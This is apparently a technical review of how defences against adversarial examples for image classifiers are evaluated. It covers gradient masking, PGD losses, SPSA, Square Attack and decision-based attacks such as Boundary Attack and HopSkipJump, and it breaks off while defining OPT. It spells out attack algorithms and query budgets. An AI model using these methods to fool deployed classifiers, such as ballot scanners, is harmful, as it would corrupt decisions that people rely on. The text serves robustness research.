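# Robustness of adversarial example defences against decision-based and transfer attacks

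## What the attacker can see, and what a black-box test is for

An adversarial example is an input, usually a photograph, altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. The attacker changes each pixel by an amount too small for a person to notice, and a network that had recognised the object with near certainty now mislabels it. Researchers described the effect in neural networks in 2013, and many proposed defences followed. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) complained in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that most of the published evaluations of these defences were soon shown to be wrong or incomplete.

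The fault often lay in the choice of attack. The standard attack follows the model's gradients, the derivatives that measure how a small change to each pixel would change the output. A defence can make these gradients useless without removing the adversarial examples, so the attack fails and the defence looks strong. Attacks that don't need the model's gradients can reveal this problem. They are also the only attacks available to someone who cannot see inside the model. Checking for misleading gradients and simulating such an attacker require rather different experiments.

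### Adversarial examples and robust accuracy

The formal definition here follows Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. A classifier computes a score $z_k(x)$ for each class $k$ and predicts the class with the highest score. Take an image $x$ whose true class is $y$, and suppose the classifier gets it right. A second image $x'$ is an adversarial example for $x$ if

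$$\arg\max_k z_k(x') \neq y \quad \text{and} \quad \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon,$$

and if $x'$ is still a valid image, with every pixel value between 0 and 1. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel value, so ε, the perturbation budget, caps how far each may move. A common choice is 8/255, which is eight steps on the 256-level scale that image files use. The definition assumes that no change within the budget alters what the picture really shows. That assumption fails for large ε: with a budget of 0.5, as Carlini and colleagues point out, an attacker can turn any image into the same solid grey.

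Robust accuracy is the share of test images for which no adversarial example exists. Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, write it as

$$\mathrm{ra}_\varepsilon = 1 - \mathbb{P}\{\exists\, \delta : \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon,\ \arg\max_k z_k(x+\delta) \neq y\}.$$

Testers cannot check the "there exists" condition by trying every candidate image. A 32 by 32 colour image holds 3,072 values, and at ε = 8/255 each can take up to 17 levels, which makes roughly $10^{3780}$ candidates. Testers instead run a particular attack and count the images on which it fails. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) traces the popularity of the term to Madry and colleagues, who used it to mean accuracy under one fixed-step attack. A published figure therefore depends on the attack as well as the model.

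A successful attack is conclusive for the image it altered, because anyone can feed that image to the model, see the wrong label and measure the size of the change. A failed attack leaves open whether no adversarial example exists or the attack missed one. Measured robust accuracy is therefore only an upper bound on the true value. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, call the gap between the true risk and the risk that a given attack reveals "obscurity". Nobody can compute this gap directly, but every stronger attack gives a new lower bound on it. Mathematical proofs can give a lower bound on robust accuracy, though Yadav and colleagues still describe such certification as hard for neural networks.

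### PGD and its two losses

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is the standard white-box attack, meaning one that uses the model's weights and gradients. It starts at the original image or at a random point within the budget, and repeats one update:

$$x^{(k+1)} = P\big(x^{(k)} + \eta \cdot \mathrm{sign}\, \nabla_x L(x^{(k)}, y)\big).$$

Here $L$ is a loss, a number that should grow as the model gets closer to a mistake. For each pixel, the gradient gives the direction that raises the loss, and the attack moves the pixel by the step size $\eta$ in that direction. The projection $P$ then clips each pixel to within ε of its original value and to the valid range. Attackers commonly run 20 to 100 steps, sometimes many more.

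Two losses are in common use. Cross-entropy is the loss that most classifiers minimise in training:

$$\mathrm{CE} = -\log p_y, \qquad p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

The second is the margin by which the highest-scoring wrong class outscores the true class, $\max_{j \ne y} z_j - z_y$. It is positive exactly when the model is wrong, which is what the attacker wants. Uesato and colleagues used it with PGD because raw scores behave more linearly than probabilities, which makes the search easier.

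The gradients show where the two part company. For cross-entropy, a little algebra gives

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = \sum_{j \neq y} p_j\, \nabla_x (z_j - z_y).$$

The cross-entropy gradient is a sum of terms that each move the image towards one rival class, weighted by that class's probability $p_j$. If the model is extremely confident in the correct class, every $p_j$ in the sum is close to zero, and so is the whole gradient. The margin loss has only one such term, for the highest-scoring rival, and its weight is always 1.

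### Natural and adversarial training

A naturally trained model is trained only to minimise the average loss on ordinary images, and it usually has almost no robustness. Yadav and colleagues trained a large convolutional network (a WideResNet-28-10) this way on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. It classified 93.57% of clean test images correctly, but only 0.02% under a PGD attack at ε = 8/255.

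Adversarial training replaces the ordinary training images with attacked ones. At each step, the developer runs an attack such as PGD against the current network, then updates the weights on the resulting images with their true labels. Training chooses the weights $\theta$ to minimise the expected value of $\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(x+\delta, y)$. The inner maximum adds a lot of computation, because every weight update requires a full attack first.

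In 2018, the network that Uesato and colleagues trained in this way kept 47% accuracy under PGD at ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. The figures have risen since then. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) cite 70.69% for a recent leading defence on the same data. Yadav and colleagues still wrote in November 2026 that few defences have proved effective apart from adversarial training and related certified defences.

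### Levels of access

A black-box attack does without weights and gradients, but the term covers attackers who see quite different things.

| What the attacker gets | Kind of attack | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The weights, and so the gradients | White-box | PGD |
| A score for every class, for each image submitted | Score-based | SPSA |
| Only the predicted label, for each image submitted | Decision-based (hard-label) | RayS |
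| Nothing before the final attempt | Transfer | PGD on another model |

In a transfer attack, the attacker makes adversarial examples on a surrogate, a model whose weights are available, and submits them to the target, hoping that both models make the same mistake. Some attackers first query the target to train the surrogate to imitate it.

SPSA is a score-based attack that estimates a gradient from how the model's scores differ between slightly altered copies of an image. Lists of attacks often put it next to decision-based attacks such as RayS, which use only labels, because neither kind needs real gradients. A defence that thresholds its outputs can stop SPSA from working, as Carlini and colleagues warn for score-based attacks in general, but thresholding does not hinder an attack that uses only labels.

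An attacker with less information needs more queries. In 2019 the same authors wrote that white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 generally converged within 100 or 1,000 iterations, while it was not unusual for a black-box attack to need over 100,000 queries. Query limits have since become tighter. Square Attack, the score-based part of the standard test AutoAttack, is limited to 5,000 queries per image in Croce and Hein's set-up.

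In all these cases, only the weights are secret. A tester should assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, even when the attacker cannot see the model itself. Computer security took this principle from cryptography.

### Gradient masking

Gradient masking is the property of a model whose gradients are useless to an attacker although adversarial examples still exist. The simplest way to produce it is to multiply the model's scores by a large constant. Suppose a model gives the true class a score of 2 and its only rival a score of 1. The rival's probability is $1/(1+e)$, about 0.27, and PGD has a usable gradient to follow. Multiplying every score by 1,000 doesn't change which score is higher on any image, so the model makes the same decisions and has the same adversarial examples. But the rival's probability is now about $10^{-434}$. The smallest positive number that 64-bit arithmetic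 can hold is around $10^{-324}$, so the computer stores zero, the cross-entropy gradient is zero, and PGD stays where it started. The scaling would barely affect PGD with the margin loss, because that gradient grows a thousandfold and PGD uses only its sign.

Croce and Hein did the reverse on a CIFAR-10 defence published in 2019. On the original model, nearly every entry of the gradient was exactly zero and PGD with cross-entropy achieved little. Dividing the scores by a constant was enough to make the attack effective. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives figures for the same defence, listed as "Neural level sets". The defence kept 79.12% accuracy under PGD with cross-entropy, 40.07% with the margin loss, and 40.15% with cross-entropy when the scores were first divided by the gap between the top two.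 Its accuracy under AutoAttack is 39.77%, so about half of the apparent robustness came from rounding error.

Changing the loss does not fix every evaluation. MMA training, another defence in the same comparison, kept between 47% and 49% accuracy under every loss that Yu and colleagues tried, but 39.76% under AutoAttack.

Gradient masking can also occur in models without a defence. Mahmood and colleagues studied naturally trained classifiers that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a paper ballot. The task is easy, and the models become extremely confident. For one filled mark, a network gave scores of 49.2 and −48.6, and in 32-bit arithmetic both the second probability and the gradient came out as zero. A similar-looking mark with scores of 18.5 and −18.1 still had a usable gradient. On one such network, PGD-style attacks with cross-entropy left 16.8% robust accuracy at ε =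 4/255 and 64.4% at ε = 255/255. The second figure cannot reflect real robustness, because at that budget the attacker can replace the whole image. With a margin-type loss, robust accuracy was zero at every budget tested.

### Black-box attacks as a diagnosis

Masking was easy to spot in the ballot result, but it is often less obvious. The usual check rests on an argument in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018). An attacker who has the weights can do everything an attacker without them can do, and more, so a black-box attack should do worse than a white-box one. If it does better, the white-box attack did not make full use of the weights, and the robust accuracy measured with it is too high. Carlini and colleagues add that the comparison should be made image by image, because two attacks with the same average may succeed on different images.

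Three models, all tested at ε = 8/255, show what the two outcomes look like.

| Model and data | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under SPSA |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained network, CIFAR-10 (Uesato and colleagues) | 47% | 51% |
| Gaussian random features, Fashion-MNIST (Yadav and colleagues) | 42.91% | 49.19% |
| Laplacian random features, KMNIST (Yadav and colleagues) | 84.62% | 30.12% |

The first row could have shown masking, because adversarial training can produce it when the attack used in training is too weak. SPSA did slightly worse than PGD, as expected, and succeeded where PGD failed on only 0.2% of images. The other two rows concern random feature classifiers, which apply a linear classifier to thousands of randomly drawn wave-like functions of the pixels. SPSA again did worse than PGD on the Gaussian version. On the Laplacian version, tested on handwritten Japanese characters,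 SPSA did better than PGD by more than 50 points.

Yadav and colleagues attribute that last case to the frequencies of the waves, which the Laplacian version draws from a distribution with many extreme values. A vanishing gradient is probably not the cause. The scores may ripple so quickly that the slope at a point poorly predicts the scores a short distance away, whereas SPSA compares points a finite distance apart and so would step over the ripples. Their SPSA used only 16 samples per gradient estimate, so 30.12% is an upper bound, and perhaps a loose one.

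*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) applied the same comparison, along with other measures, to published defences and found signs of masking in two of them, Feature Scatter and Adversarial Interpolation.

SPSA doing better than PGD indicates that a model masks its gradients, but SPSA doing worse does not rule masking out. Yadav and colleagues conclude from worse SPSA results that a model does not mask its gradients, which is likely right for most of their models. But a model on which both attacks fail could produce the same pattern. Carlini and colleagues name randomised models as the most common case in which gradient-free attacks fail too, at least as of 2019.

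### Black-box attacks as a measure of risk

The other reason to run a black-box attack is to estimate the risk of a real one. A company that keeps its weights on its own servers wants to know how often an outsider would succeed and how much effort it would take. That depends largely on how many queries the attack needs, what the service returns for each query, and whether the attacker could obtain a good surrogate. The number of queries hardly matters for diagnosis, because a tester with the weights can run a million.

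Papers sometimes use one black-box experiment both to estimate how much effort an outsider would need and to check for gradient masking. *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (2025) reports that Square Attack changed the answer on 24.3% of inputs after 2,847 queries on average, and that HopSkipJump, a decision-based attack, did so on 18.7% with 1,923. These figures are useful estimates of that effort. The paper also takes the rough agreement between its black-box and white-box results as evidence against masking, but this evidence is weaker, because a low success rate at a few thousand queries may only mean that the attack stopped early.

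Sometimes a test should assume an attacker who knows the model. Voluntary US guidelines for voting machines require vendors to publish how they classify a mark, which is why Mahmood and colleagues treat white-box attacks on ballots as realistic. Elections can also tolerate much less error than image benchmarks. In their worked example, one candidate leads by 41.5% to 39.5% and 12% of ballots leave the race blank. An attack that succeeds on one bubble in ten is enough to reverse the result, although the equivalent 90% robust accuracy would be excellent on CIFAR-10.

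A model can resist black-box attacks but fail against white-box ones. The winner of a 2017 defence competition, a network that cleans images before classifying them, withstood more than 100 black-box attacks from entrants who did not know which defence they faced. Uesato and colleagues found that it kept 75% accuracy on ImageNet, a large set of photographs, against examples transferred from the undefended classifier at ε = 2/255. When they ran PGD through the cleaning network and the classifier together, accuracy fell to 0%.

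## SPSA: estimating a gradient from the model's scores

SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation) is a method that James Spall published in 1992 for optimising a quantity that one can measure but not differentiate. In 2018 Uesato and colleagues turned it into an attack on image classifiers. The attack estimates the gradient, then proceeds much like PGD.

### The algorithm

The attack minimises a function $f(x)$, the margin loss with its sign reversed, so a negative $f$ means that the model is wrong. The attacker starts from a random image within the budget and repeats these steps:

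1. Draw $n$ random directions $v_1, \dots, v_n$. Each direction has one entry per pixel value, and each entry is +1 or −1 with equal probability.
2. For each direction, query the model at $x + \delta v_i$ and at $x - \delta v_i$, where $\delta$ is a small number.
3. Compute $g_i = \dfrac{f(x+\delta v_i) - f(x-\delta v_i)}{2\delta}\, v_i$.
4. Average the $g_i$ to get the gradient estimate $\hat g$.
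5. Move to $x - \alpha \hat g$, where $\alpha$ is the step size.
6. Project the result back into the permitted region.

Uesato and colleagues passed the average to Adam, a standard optimiser that adapts the step size for each pixel value, and stopped once $f$ fell below −5. Dong, Fu and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification*, used only the sign of each entry, as PGD does. δ sets how far the test queries are from the current image, while ε limits how far the final image can be from the original.

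### Why the average approximates the gradient

Take $f(x) = 3x_1 - 2x_2$, whose gradient is (3, −2). Along the direction (1, 1), a step of δ raises $f$ by $3\delta - 2\delta = \delta$, and a step backwards lowers it by the same amount. The difference between the two values of $f$, divided by 2δ, is 1, and multiplying this by the direction gives the estimate (1, 1). Along (1, −1), the same calculation gives 5, so the estimate is (5, −5). Neither estimate is accurate on its own, and (1, 1) has the wrong sign for $x_2$, but their mean is (3, −2), the exact gradient. The two remaining directions, (−1, −1) and (−1, 1), give the same two estimates.

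With $D$ pixel values and gradient $g$, the difference in step 3 is close to $\sum_j g_j v_j$ when δ is small. Multiplying by the direction's $k$-th entry gives the estimate for pixel value $k$:

$$g_k + \sum_{j \ne k} g_j v_j v_k.$$

The first term is the answer. The rest is interference from all the other pixel values, which the attacker changed at the same time. Each product $v_j v_k$ is +1 as often as −1, so the interference averages out to zero over many directions. But a larger image adds more terms to the sum. Hübotter, Thill and colleagues (2026), in *An Educated Guess*, worked out the size of the error for the closely related problem of training a network without gradients. Their formula carries over to ±1 directions in an attack as

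$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat g - g\|^2 = \frac{D-1}{n}\,\|g\|^2.$$

In the example, $D = 2$, $n = 1$ and $\|g\|^2 = 13$, and the squared distance from each of the two estimates to the true gradient is indeed 13.

Natural evolution strategies (NES), a method related to SPSA, draws the entries of each direction from a Gaussian distribution, which changes $D - 1$ to $D + 1$ in the formula. *Learning Dynamics of Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2026) also finds that ±1 directions give a smaller second moment, but their relative advantage shrinks as the dimension grows. The two attacks are nearly interchangeable on images.

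The table applies the formula to some typical set-ups. The last column estimates how often SPSA gets the right sign for a pixel value with a gradient of typical size, assuming the interference is normally distributed.

| Images | Pixel values | Directions per step | Squared error ÷ squared gradient | Right sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 784 | 16 | 49 | 56% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 128 | 24 | 58% |
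| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 8,192 | 0.4 | 95% |
| ImageNet, 224 by 224 | 150,528 | 8,192 | 18 | 59% |

Getting only 59% of the signs right is often enough. Over 150,000 pixel values, the small surplus of correct moves adds up to a meaningful change in $f$, and some of the errors cancel because SPSA draws new directions at every step.

Measuring one pixel value at a time takes $2D$ queries for a full gradient, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes, or about 300,000 for the ImageNet picture. SPSA can take a step after two queries, whatever the size of the image, but those two queries give only a rough estimate of the gradient. An accurate estimate would still take about as many queries as measuring each pixel value, because $n$ has to be of the order of $D$.

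### How many queries a run needs

In their main experiments, Uesato and colleagues used 8,192 directions per step and at most 100 steps. Each direction takes two queries, so an attack used 16,384 queries per step and up to 1,638,400 per image. If a paper's "batch size" counts queries instead of directions, such totals halve. Many of the attacks ended within ten steps, so about 160,000 queries or fewer would have been enough.

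Attacks on undefended models need far fewer queries, at least on small images. Accuracy on a naturally trained CIFAR-10 network fell below 5% after 2,048 queries. ImageNet was harder to attack. The same paper compares SPSA with NES and with ZOO, which estimates the gradient one coordinate at a time, on a ResNet-50, a common convolutional network. The attacks used 100 images at ε = 2/255 and ran for up to 300 steps. The model's accuracy without an attack was 75%.

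| Batch size | Accuracy under SPSA | Under NES | Under ZOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 29% | 30% | 72% |
| 512 | 21% | 22% | 69% |
| 2,048 | 2% | 2% | 43% |
| 8,192 | 0% | 0% | 10% |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to ZOO, which ran without the shortcuts its inventors used on ImageNet. The SPSA column matters more here because the model has no defence, yet a tester who stopped at a batch size of 256 would have reported 29% robust accuracy.

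### Why finite steps help

SPSA measures how the model's scores change over a finite distance around the current image, whereas the gradient describes only the change in an infinitely small region. This can make a large difference when a defence has made the gradient useless.

A function that rounds its input to the nearest whole number has a derivative of zero at 3.2, although it rises over longer distances. With δ = 0.5, the two queries are at 3.7 and 2.7, which round to 4 and 3, and the estimated slope is 1. With δ = 0.1, both queries round to 3 and the estimate is zero, so the step has to be large enough for the queries to round to different numbers. JPEG compression converts each small block of the image into frequencies and rounds their strengths, which amounts to thousands of rounded numbers per image. An SPSA query shifts every pixel, so some of these numbers will usually cross a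 rounding threshold and change the scores.

Gradients can also vanish when a defence processes the image through a long chain of computations, because the chain rule multiplies one derivative per stage and the product can shrink to almost nothing. SPSA avoids computing this product by running the whole defence forwards and using the output scores. However, its finite steps do not help if $f$ is flat over the whole distance that SPSA tests.

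### Obscurity, and three defences tested again

Uesato and colleagues used SPSA to measure how much earlier evaluations had missed. They define the true adversarial risk as the average loss under the worst permitted change to each image,

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \ell(m_\theta(x'), y)\Big],$$

where $m_\theta$ is the model and $\ell$ the loss. A particular attack $a$ finds only its own candidate $a(x)$ for each image, and so reveals the smaller risk $\hat L(\theta, a) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(m_\theta(a(x)), y)]$. Obscurity is the difference, $L(\theta) - \hat L(\theta, a)$.

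If the loss counts mistakes, obscurity equals measured robust accuracy minus true robust accuracy. A model can have high obscurity to one attack and none to another. The definition also suggests that, before running an attack, a tester can ask whether it would find adversarial examples if the model had any.

JPEG compression probably did not make the classifier more robust. Guo and colleagues had proposed compressing each image before classifying it, among other image transformations, and evaluated the defence on adversarial examples made on the undefended model. Uesato and colleagues repeated this evaluation with PGD on ImageNet at ε = 2/255 and JPEG quality 75. Accuracy was 0% without the defence and 15% with it. But an example that fools the classifier alone may not survive compression, and an attacker who knows about the compression can look for one that does. When Uesato and colleagues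 used SPSA to query the compression and classifier together, accuracy fell to 0%.

PixelDefend had looked much stronger. Before classifying an image, it changes each pixel value by up to 16/255 to make the image more probable according to a generative model, a network that estimates how probable an image is. The defence assumes that adversarial examples are improbable images, so this should undo the attack. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, it kept 75% accuracy against examples made with a single large gradient step on the undefended network. Gradients through the purification process vanish, so a direct white-box attack was impractical. SPSA reduced accuracy to about 10%, so the defence's obscurity to the earlier attack was about 65 percentage points.

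That figure is imprecise because it comes from only 100 images. PixelDefend is slow and SPSA has to run it many thousands of times, which made a larger test impractical. Sampling error alone means the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 5% to 18%. The test also replaced the defence's pixel-by-pixel search with gradient steps. Neither limitation makes the original 75% credible, and a longer attack might well have lowered accuracy further.

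The same generative model did no better as a detector. With a threshold that wrongly rejected 1% of ordinary images, it caught 99.7% of standard PGD examples, but none once the attacker added the image's probability to the PGD objective. Gradient attacks also broke the denoiser and the random-padding defence in the same paper, so SPSA was unnecessary in all three cases.

On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, however, SPSA did slightly worse than PGD. Uesato and colleagues cautiously took this as further evidence that PGD is close to the best possible attack on differentiable classifiers. Later tests do not fully support this. *SORA* (2026) reports that several CIFAR-10 networks adversarially trained with ten-step PGD keep 50% to 52% accuracy under ten-step PGD but only 46% to 47% under AutoAttack. Uesato and colleagues used the margin loss and more than ten steps, so their PGD figure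 may have been closer to the network's true robustness. Even so, SPSA's failure to beat PGD was only weak evidence that no other attack could.

### How testers handle such defences now

Testers in 2026 would rarely choose SPSA for a JPEG defence. They use BPDA, a white-box method that needs less computation. It runs the defence normally but computes the gradient as if the hard-to-differentiate step left the image unchanged. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that this works on JPEG and simple filters because their output stays close to their input. BPDA works much less well on diffusion purifiers, because they change even clean images considerably. These purifiers, the modern successors of PixelDefend, add noise to an image and then remove it with a generative model.

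Attacking diffusion purifiers also takes a lot of compute. *Keep It Real* (2025) trained a separate network to imitate one such purifier and took gradients through the imitation. This took about 2,000 GPU hours, and the attack failed, probably because the purifier's output varies too much from run to run. Exact gradients could be computed for a weaker purifier with only nine steps, and the attack on it succeeded in two days on two GPUs.

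Exact gradients have since become practical for larger purifiers. The attack in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) differentiates through every denoising step, recomputing intermediate results as needed to save memory, and uses BPDA only for JPEG. *NADD* (2026) approximates the gradient by running the purifier with fewer, longer steps, and averages over 20 random draws. *PurSAMERE* (2026) uses BPDA with up to 200 steps. Better white-box attacks have therefore largely replaced SPSA against purifiers, the kind of defence that made it well known.

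### Square Attack

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) is a stronger general black-box check than SPSA. It uses random search instead of estimating gradients. At each step, it proposes a change, queries the model once, and keeps the change only if it brings the model closer to a mistake.

The attack begins by covering the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, every colour channel is randomly raised or lowered by the full budget ε. At each iteration, the attacker picks a randomly placed square and, for each colour channel, proposes setting the whole square to either +ε or −ε relative to the original image. The attacker keeps the square if it lowers the loss, which is the same margin that SPSA uses, and otherwise discards it and tries another.

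The squares shrink on a fixed schedule, so the attack finds the rough pattern first and refines it later. On ImageNet they start at 5% of the image's area, which is about 50 pixels wide in a 224-pixel image. In a run of 10,000 queries the area halves eight times, and the last squares are about 3 pixels wide.

Two choices account for most of the attack's efficiency. First, every proposal uses the full budget, because successful L∞ attacks tend to end up changing nearly all pixel values by +ε or −ε. Second, the changed pixels form squares, which suit convolutional networks because their filters operate on small square windows. For a given number of changed pixels, a square contains the most complete windows. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested the use of squares on a naturally trained ResNet-50 at ε = 0.05. Changing scattered pixels with independent signs took 401 queries on average, and changing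 solid squares took 73. Replacing the striped starting perturbation with a random one raised the average from 73 to 91.

Across three undefended ImageNet networks, the attack needed 197, 73 and 31 queries on average and failed on at most 0.3% of images. On the third network the median was a single query, so the random stripes alone were often enough. SPSA used tens or hundreds of thousands of queries. The gap is large, but we can't tell its exact size from these figures because the test conditions differed. The attack's budget of ε = 0.05, about 13/255, was more than six times the budget in the ImageNet tests by Uesato and colleagues, who had also tuned SPSA for reliability rather than query efficiency.

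Random search may also cope better with gradient masking, which can hamper attacks based on finite differences too, as Andriushchenko and colleagues point out. They tested logit squeezing, a defence that keeps the model's scores small, on CIFAR-10 at ε = 16/255. A single run of PGD left the model with 27.0% accuracy, and Bandits, an attack that builds on finite-difference estimates, left 27.7%. Square Attack, which uses random search, left 7.2%, and PGD restarted 100 times left 1.7%. Bandits is a different attack from SPSA, and SPSA with a huge batch might have done better. But a tester who compared only single-run PGD with Bandits would have found similar accuracies, both more than 25 points too high.

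Square Attack became the black-box part of AutoAttack in 2020, and researchers soon began using it instead of SPSA. *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2020), for instance, tried both and reported Square Attack results for all defences because that attack was stronger.

### When SPSA fails to find anything

The most common reason for a misleading result is a small batch. *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness* (2019) first used a batch of 128, then raised it to 4,096 and 8,192. Accuracy under SPSA moved towards the PGD figure as the batch grew, so part of the original gap had come from noise. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) used a batch of 8,192 and 40 steps, and reported 64.9% accuracy under SPSA against 61.1% under PGD. This narrow gap makes the check more convincing, because an attack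 almost as strong as PGD would have a fair chance of beating it if the gradients were misleading.

Large batches make SPSA slow, so evaluators may have to test fewer images or run fewer steps. *Increasing-Margin Adversarial (IMA) Training to Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks* (2020) tested only 100 images per data set because a batch of 2,048 was so slow. With fewer steps, the attack may stop before it reaches an adversarial example. When Uesato and colleagues held the total number of queries constant, large batches took longer to produce their first successes but found adversarial examples more reliably in the end.

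Uesato and colleagues set δ to 0.01, which on a scale from 0 to 1 is about two and a half of the 256 levels in an image file. Dong and colleagues used 0.001, a quarter of one level. If a service accepts only ordinary image files, or a defence rounds its input to whole levels, rounding can erase a change this small. The two queries then return identical scores and the estimated gradient is zero.

Randomised models cause the opposite problem. The two queries in a pair use different random draws, so their scores would differ even if the images were the same, and dividing by 2δ magnifies the difference. Some defences add noise for this reason. If the randomness gives $f$ a standard deviation of $s$, it adds noise with standard deviation $s/(\sqrt{2}\,\delta)$ to every entry of a single estimate. That is 71 times $s$ at δ = 0.01 and 707 times $s$ at δ = 0.001. Averaging over $n$ directions divides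 the noise by $\sqrt n$, so halving it takes four times as many directions.

### Budgets in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers still use SPSA, but with smaller budgets. *DeepProv* (2025) lists it among several attacks for testing repaired networks. Yadav and colleagues tested kernel machines using 16 directions per step for most models and 32 for some, and capped δ at 0.001.

The results show that such a run can rule out little. On handwritten Japanese characters at ε = 40/255, one of their support vector machines kept 69.24% accuracy under SPSA and 11.37% under PGD. PGD clearly works on this model. But if masking had raised the accuracy under PGD by 30 or 40 points, SPSA would still have been the weaker attack, so the comparison would not have revealed the masking.

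The next table compares the maximum number of queries per image in several set-ups, counting two queries per direction for SPSA. It includes the "standard" SPSA settings from *Guided Adversarial Attack*.

| Source | Attack | Queries per step | Steps | Maximum per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues, 2018 | SPSA | 16,384 | 100 | 1,638,400 |
| *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, 2019 | SPSA | 16,384 | 40 | 655,360 |
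| *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, 2020 | SPSA | 256 | 100 | 25,600 |
| AutoAttack, 2020 | Square Attack | 1 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

Other recent work uses methods related to SPSA. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) builds on NES, Bandits and Square Attack, among others. *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (2026) ran NES for ten steps, each with 20 pairs of queries and one extra query, for a total of 410 queries. Such a small budget is more defensible there because a network traffic record has far fewer features than a photograph has pixels, and the noise in the gradient estimate grows with the number of features.

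Square Attack is now often used for the purpose for which Uesato and colleagues proposed SPSA. Spiking networks, for example, pass on all-or-nothing pulses, so a gradient attack on them needs an artificial gradient, and its success depends on which one the tester picks. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025) therefore tried several such gradients and added Square Attack at various query limits. *Contract And Conquer* (2026) uses Square Attack as a baseline with only 500 queries per image, or 300 for one network, at the large perturbation budget of ε = 32/255. Those query limits are suitable for comparing how quickly attacks succeed, but they are far too low for a failed attack to be much evidence that a defence is robust.

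## RayS and other attacks that use only the predicted label

SPSA and Square Attack both rely on changes in the model's scores, but many services return only a label. If an attacker slightly alters a photograph that the model classifies confidently, in any direction, the label stays the same. SPSA would therefore compare two identical labels and estimate a gradient of zero.

The label changes only when the image crosses the decision boundary, the surface that separates the images a model labels correctly from those it gets wrong. Even almost identical images get different labels if they are on opposite sides of this surface, so queries near it are informative. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-Label Attacks with Transfer-Based Priors* that this abrupt change in label makes the attacker's objective discontinuous, with a jump at the boundary and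 flat regions nearly everywhere else.

Decision-based attacks therefore tend to work in the opposite direction from score-based ones. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan et al., 2023) describes a score-based attack as starting from a correctly classified image and trying to cross the boundary within the budget. A decision-based attack starts beyond the boundary, with a change that may be far too large, and shrinks the change while keeping the label wrong.

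Attacks that ignore a model's scores have an advantage when the model masks its gradients. Scaling up the scores, for example, has no effect on an attack that uses only labels. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, add that some robust training methods surround each image with a plateau on which the scores barely change. An attack that starts on the far side of the decision boundary doesn't need a slope on that plateau.

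### Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump

Brendel and his co-authors introduced Boundary Attack, the first decision-based attack that worked on deep networks trained on ImageNet. It is a random walk:

1. Generate images of random noise until the model assigns one a wrong label.
2. Take a random sideways step that keeps the distance from the original photograph the same.
3. Take a small step towards the original.
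4. Query the model. Keep the new image if its label is still wrong, and otherwise go back and draw another step.

To make the model output a particular class, the attacker starts from a real image of that class instead of noise.

The attack adjusts both step sizes as it runs. If the boundary is nearly flat over the length of a sideways step, about half of these steps should stay on the wrong side. If far fewer do, the steps are too long for the local shape of the boundary, so the attack shortens them. It also shortens the step towards the original when too many attempts fail, and it has converged once this step approaches zero.

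Brendel and colleagues compared Boundary Attack with white-box attacks by L2 distance, the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes. On 250 ImageNet images and a ResNet-50, the median squared distance per pixel value was $1.0 \times 10^{-7}$ for Boundary Attack, $2.2 \times 10^{-7}$ for the Carlini–Wagner attack and $0.75 \times 10^{-7}$ for DeepFool, which repeatedly treats the classifier as linear. Labels alone were enough to find changes about as small as those from attacks with full access to the model. However, Boundary Attack needs many queries. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* that it samples almost blindly and makes little use of earlier answers.

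HopSkipJump, published by Chen, Jordan and Wainwright in 2020, uses queries more efficiently. Once it has an image on the boundary, it queries many copies, each with a small random displacement. It adds up the displacements that gave a wrong label and subtracts those that gave the correct one. The total points roughly perpendicular to the boundary, into the misclassified region. This estimate is much like SPSA's, with +1 or −1 in place of a difference in scores. The attack steps in that direction, then uses binary search along the line back to the original photograph to find a closer boundary point.

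### OPT and Sign-OPT

OPT (2019) and Sign-OPT (2020) turn the problem into one with a continuous objective. Instead of moving an image along the boundary, they fix the original image $x$ and ask how far away the boundary is in a given direction $d$:

$$g(d) = \inf\{\, r > 0 : \text{the model mislabels } x + r\,d \,\}.$$

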